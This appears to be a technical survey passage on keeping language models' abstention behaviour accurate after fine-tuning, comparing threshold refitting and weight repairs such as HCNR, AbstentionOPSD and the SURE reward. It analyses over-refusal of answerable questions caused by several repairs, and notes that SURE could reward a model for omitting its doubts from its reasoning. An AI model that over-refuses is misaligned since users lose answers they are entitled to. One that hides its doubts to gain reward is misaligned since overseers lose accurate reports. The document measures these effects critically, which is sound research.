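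Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct (p = 0.7), and the cut-off passes 80% of the correct answers (C = 0.8) and 40% of the wrong ones (W = 0.4). Accuracy among the answers that pass is then 82%, a gain of 0.12. If training raises W to 0.8 as well, the gain is zero. Moving the cut-off until only 30% of both kinds pass still leaves accuracy at 70%. If C never exceeds W at any cut-off, no cut-off improves accuracy.

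Real updates usually damage the ranking of questions by confidence without destroying it. In the experiment by Sumit and colleagues, ordinary training barely changed AUROC (0.711 before, 0.704 after), but accuracy on the fifth of questions with the highest confidence fell from 87% to 80%. These are the questions that a system with a strict threshold answers. A new temperature can restore the average confidence, but it would leave most of these errors near the top of the ranking.

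Sometimes a model's confidence scores rank its decisions too poorly for a new threshold to help. On the banking and financial news questions, before any update on those tasks, 30–60% of the decisions in Qwen3-0.6B's most confident 5% were wrong, so Saeed and colleagues could not have met a 10% error target with any useful threshold. Such cases need a better confidence score or a better model.

Refitting the threshold also can't undo refusals trained into the weights, because a threshold can withhold an answer but can't supply one. None of these trials used a model trained to refuse, so they didn't test this limit. In the earlier made-up case of 1,000 questions, a perfect threshold would remove the updated model's 50 errors and raise its score from 400 to 550. To reach 700, the model would also have to answer the 150 questions that it could answer correctly but refuses.

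A system could get around this by telling the model to answer every question and using only the threshold to choose which answers to show users. The policy would then no longer use the trained refusals and would depend entirely on how well the score ranks forced answers.

### Deciding when to refit

A team with a labelled set can check the model after every fine-tuning, distillation or quantization, without waiting for a warning sign. Running a few hundred questions through each new version takes little compute compared with training it. The comparison should include the answer rate and the error rate at the old threshold, AUROC, and the accuracy of forced answers to questions the model refuses.

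| Result for the new model | Response |
|---|---|
| Answer rate and error rate about the same | Keep the cut-off |
| Either rate has moved, AUROC about the same | Refit the cut-off |
| AUROC has fallen | Refit for safety, then find a better score or retrain |
| Many refused questions answered correctly when forced | Retrain the refusals, or screen forced answers with a threshold |

Small changes in the error rate will be hard to detect. With 120 answers and a true error rate of 10%, the measured rate has a standard error of 2.7 points, so a move from 10% to 12% could easily be chance. The team can learn more by looking at the questions on which the old and new versions' decisions differed.

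Without labels, the team can still compare the two versions' confidence on the same questions. If the distributions differ a lot, the team has good reason to collect labels. Similar distributions are weaker evidence that the old threshold still works, because accuracy may have changed while confidence stayed the same.

Changes in what users ask need continuous monitoring, and monitoring confidence alone can miss them. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of questions in which some options became the correct answer much more often. Alarms based on confidence detected at most 1% of these changes. An alarm based on how often the model chose each option detected 95–99%, after about 36 questions, but it went off in 6–10% of streams in which nothing had changed.

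After an alarm, a team can switch to a stricter threshold until labels arrive. In the simulations with general exam questions, this cut the share of streams that exceeded a 10% error rate from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

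## Trials of small repairs to the weights

Removing a refusal that a model learned in training requires changing its weights, but the change can be small. Researchers have made models abstain far more often with a few minutes of computation, or by training on a single question. But most of these repairs are made without checking which questions the new model can answer, and they often make the model refuse more answerable questions.

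### Relabelling with the new model

The most direct repair is to repeat refusal-aware tuning, with labels based on how often the updated model answers each question correctly. These questions should not have been used in the update, and the team should test the repaired model on other questions, since the tuning may have changed which questions it can answer correctly.

Cheng and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 87,622 questions, or about 876,000 in all, to fit such a policy to Llama-2-7b-chat. A repair can be much smaller. In a trial by Shi and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, this kind of tuning used 5,000 examples and took about nine minutes on one GPU, so obtaining the reference answers may cost more than the computation.

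A team can reuse its old questions and reference answers, but not its old labels. In the made-up case of 1,000 questions, 200 of the old labels would be wrong.

The new labels can also go out of date during the repair. The trial tuning in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* is meant to prevent this, but it doubles the sampling to 20 answers per open-ended question.

The main risk of this repair is over-refusal, which preference training can reduce. Cheng and colleagues first tuned the model on half of the relabelled data, then sampled its responses to the other half. They used direct preference optimization to favour correct answers over refusals on known questions, and refusals over wrong answers on unknown ones. On TriviaQA, correct answers rose from 28.6% with ordinary tuning to 39.3%, while appropriate refusals fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. The sum of correct answers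 and appropriate refusals rose by 3 points on TriviaQA but fell by 3 points on Natural Questions.

They also trained a version on a mix of labels made with different cut-offs and stated the matching confidence level in each prompt. A team could then make the model more or less cautious without retraining it.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) uses the sampled success rate to weight each training example by how well the model already knows the answer. It also teaches the model to produce a special "I don't know" marker when its knowledge is insufficient. CaOPD similarly uses the student's own success rate as the target for its stated confidence.

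### Putting old weights back

Shi and colleagues propose honesty-critical neuron restoration (HCNR), which returns part of the fine-tuned model to its earlier state. A "neuron" here is one row of a layer's weight matrix. The method relies on their finding that probes still separate answerable from unanswerable questions after fine-tuning.

HCNR first estimates how much each neuron matters for honesty and for the task, using 128 examples of each. The estimate is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's weights. Each neuron then gets a priority:

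priority = honesty importance × ln(honesty importance / task importance).

A neuron with an importance of 4 for honesty and 1 for the task has a priority of 5.5. If both are 4, its priority is zero. HCNR selects the half of the neurons with the highest priority in each layer, then keeps only those in the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed the selected neurons most. It resets the weights of the remaining neurons, 20% of the total, to their values before fine-tuning.

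Fine-tuning changed the weights that the restored neurons originally worked with, so HCNR adjusts these neurons to bring each layer's outputs on the honesty examples closer to the original model's. The other 80% of the weights keep their fine-tuned values. The whole procedure takes about four minutes and needs no training steps, but it requires both the original and the fine-tuned weights.

On FalseQA, HCNR raised the F1 score for identifying unanswerable questions from 56.5 to 68.3, but the gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 23.3 to 17.6 points.

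These two figures are enough to estimate the refusal rates. If a test has equal numbers of both kinds of question, and the model refuses a share r of the unanswerable ones and f of the answerable ones, then

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f).

FalseQA is part of UnknownBench, along with NEC, whose questions are about invented concepts, and RefuNQ, whose questions are real search queries with such concepts inserted. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) removed some questions from each set to make the numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions equal. The table's estimates rely on the assumption that these numbers were about equal in Shi and colleagues' tests too. Each middle cell gives the estimated share of unanswerable questions refused, then the share of answerable ones.

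| Version of the model | FalseQA | NEC | RefuNQ | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on HotpotQA | 50%, 26% | 24%, 10% | 20%, 3% | 30.7% |
| Tuned again on "I don't know" data | 86%, 65% | 98%, 89% | 83%, 51% | 27.1% |
| HCNR | 89%, 71% | 82%, 46% | 79%, 41% | 30.3% |

On FalseQA, HCNR seems to have raised refusals of answerable questions from about 26% to 71%. Its F1 score there is barely above the 66.7 a model would get by refusing everything. On the other two sets, HCNR also made the model better at telling answerable from unanswerable questions, and the gap between their refusal rates more than doubled. Some refusals of answerable questions may be appropriate, since the model may not know the answers, but increases of 36 to 45 points suggest a good deal of over-refusal.

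Shi and colleagues also tested parts of HCNR separately. The table gives averages over five tests.

| Version of the model | F1 | Gap in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on HotpotQA | 52.0 | 31.1 points |
| Random neurons restored, no adjustment | 54.2 | 23.0 points |
| Selected neurons restored, no adjustment | 66.0 | 33.1 points |
| Random neurons restored and adjusted | 65.4 | 36.3 points |
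| Selected neurons restored and adjusted (HCNR) | 72.8 | 42.6 points |

The adjustment improved the gap more than the selection of neurons did. HCNR pulls the model's outputs towards those of the original model, so it restores earlier abstention behaviour without measuring what the model now knows. If the original model refused a question because it lacked the answer, HCNR could bring back that refusal after the model has learned the answer.

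The HotpotQA results partly test this. Accuracy fell by only 0.35 points, or about one in 90 correct answers, so the repair can't have brought back many needless refusals on that task. But HCNR uses HotpotQA examples to decide which neurons to leave unchanged, and it may not protect abilities those examples don't cover. Overall accuracy also counts both answers the model learned during fine-tuning and answers it already knew.

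### Ten steps on one question

*AbstentionOPSD* teaches a model to abstain without an instruction as a frozen copy of it, the teacher, does with one. The student sees only the question about the payphone call with a missing price. At each of ten steps, it writes 32 responses, and training reduces the average difference between its next-word probabilities and the teacher's:

loss = (1/T) × Σ KL(student without instruction ‖ teacher with instruction),

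where T is the number of words or word pieces in the response. Dividing by T stops very long responses from dominating the update.

The test has 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions on mathematics, history and science. The models in the table had no instruction about abstaining, except in the rows marked "instruction".

| Model | Unanswerable, abstained | Answerable, correct | Answerable, abstained |
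|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on 1,120 questions | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on one question | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction | 78.7% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on 1,120 questions | 79.0% | 91.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on one question | 85.9% | 89.1% | 2.6% |

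The 4B model abstained on about 158 more unanswerable questions and lost about 12 correct answers. But more than half of the test questions were unanswerable, probably a much larger share than among most users' questions. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the change improves the score only if at least about 9% of questions are unanswerable. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is about 4%.

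The missing information seems to cause the effect, since abstention did not improve when the researchers trained on a version with the price restored. The choice of question also matters. The payphone question gave the best overall result of those they tried on the 4B model. Two questions from the middle of their candidate ranking raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 82–83% but lowered correct answers to 80–83%. Two from the bottom had almost no effect.

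The number of steps also matters. Overall accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B, counting appropriate abstentions as correct, peaked at 80.4% after four steps and fell to 73.1% after ten. The paper attributes the drop to growing caution, but the final model abstained on only 0.3% of the answerable questions. It abstained on 64.1% of the unanswerable ones, down from 69.6% with the instruction alone, so it seems to have lost some of its earlier gain in abstention.

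If a developer runs this repair after an update, the teacher is a copy of the updated model, so its decisions can reflect newly learned answers and are less likely than HCNR's to be out of date. But the method never checks whether an answer is correct, so its new estimate of the boundary is only as accurate as the teacher's decisions. The researchers note that longer training increased abstention on hard science questions, where a gap in knowledge can resemble a missing premise.

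The teacher must also respond to the instruction, and a damaged model may not. When Shi and colleagues added examples of suitable refusals to the prompt of their HotpotQA model, its average F1 score fell from 52 to 26, so a prompted copy of that model might be a poor teacher. An earlier version might teach abstention better, but the student would also learn that version's old boundary between answering and abstaining.

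### A reward for stopping early

Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward, called SURE, for models that notice missing information and keep reasoning anyway:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k) / n.

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If no sentence mentions it, the last term is zero.

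A model that notices the gap in sentence 5 scores 0.625 if it abstains after 20 sentences and about 0.92 if it abstains after 6. A wrong guess never scores more than 0.5, so appropriate abstention always scores higher. But a wrong guess scores higher if the reasoning never mentions the gap, which could teach a model to leave out its doubts.

Three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion were trained using GRPO. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, compared with 10% in the main mixture that reversed the hallucination tax. Abstention recall rose by about 15 points on average, accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

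Simply rewarding correct answers and appropriate abstentions increased abstention more. The table gives results on *AbstentionBench* for the smaller models.

| Training | Recall, subjective or false-premise | Recall, other | Accuracy, subjective or false-premise sets | Accuracy, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| SURE | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Correctness only | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

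The penalty for continuing to reason therefore seems useful mainly for preserving correct answers.

SURE needs far more compute than the other repairs, with 50–200 training steps and 45–648 GPU-hours per model, including the use of a second model to judge the responses. Much of that training may be unnecessary. On a set of school maths problems, Qwen3-4B's reported accuracy fell from 95.4% after 20 steps to 76.2% after 200, and its abstention recall fell from 0.766 to 0.726. The accuracy drop is so large that the two versions may not have answered the same questions, but it is still worth testing early checkpoints before committing to a full run.

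In another test, the SURE version of Qwen3-4B abstained on 18.4% of answerable questions. The original model abstained on 33.3% of them with a probe that interrupted its reasoning when a question seemed unanswerable. There is no figure for the original model without the probe, so it's unclear how much over-refusal SURE added.

SURE re-estimates part of the boundary because it rewards the current model for correct answers. If the training questions include one that the model used to refuse but has since learned to answer, the reward can discourage that refusal. But as with the reward that reversed the hallucination tax, the model earns nothing for admitting ignorance on an answerable question.

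### New abilities and old refusals

None of these trials tested whether a repair brings back refusals that new knowledge has made unnecessary. A simple test would be to list the questions that a model got wrong before an update and right afterwards, apply the repair, and count how many of them the model now refuses. Questions that the model got right both times would serve as a control. If the repaired model refused a much larger share of the newly learned questions than of the control questions, the repair would have restored part of the old boundary between answering and refusing.

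An outdated abstention policy can be much better than none. Suppose the updated model in the made-up case has stopped abstaining altogether. It gets 700 questions right and 300 wrong, so with a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer it scores −200. Restoring the old policy exactly would raise the score to 400, and fitting a new one perfectly would raise it to 700. A quick restoration could therefore serve as a stopgap while a team measures which questions the new model can answer.

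A team that also uses a confidence threshold should refit it after any repair to the weights.

| Method | Labels | Training steps | Access needed | Error it corrects | Measures the new model's knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration replay | 200 questions with correct answers per task | None | Answer probabilities | Stale threshold, in either direction | Yes |
| Rescaling confidence without labels | None | None | Probabilities from the new model and a reference model | Shift in overall confidence | No |
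| Relabelling and tuning | Correct answers to a few thousand questions | One short tuning run | Weights | Under-refusal and, in principle, over-refusal | Yes |
| HCNR | 128 honesty examples and 128 task examples | None | Old and new weights | Under-refusal | No |
| *AbstentionOPSD* | None, but one unanswerable question | 10 | Weights | Under-refusal, mainly on unanswerable questions | Only through the model's own judgement |
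| SURE | Correct answers and answerability labels | 50–200 | Weights and a judge model | Under-refusal, mainly on unanswerable questions | Partly, on answerable training questions |
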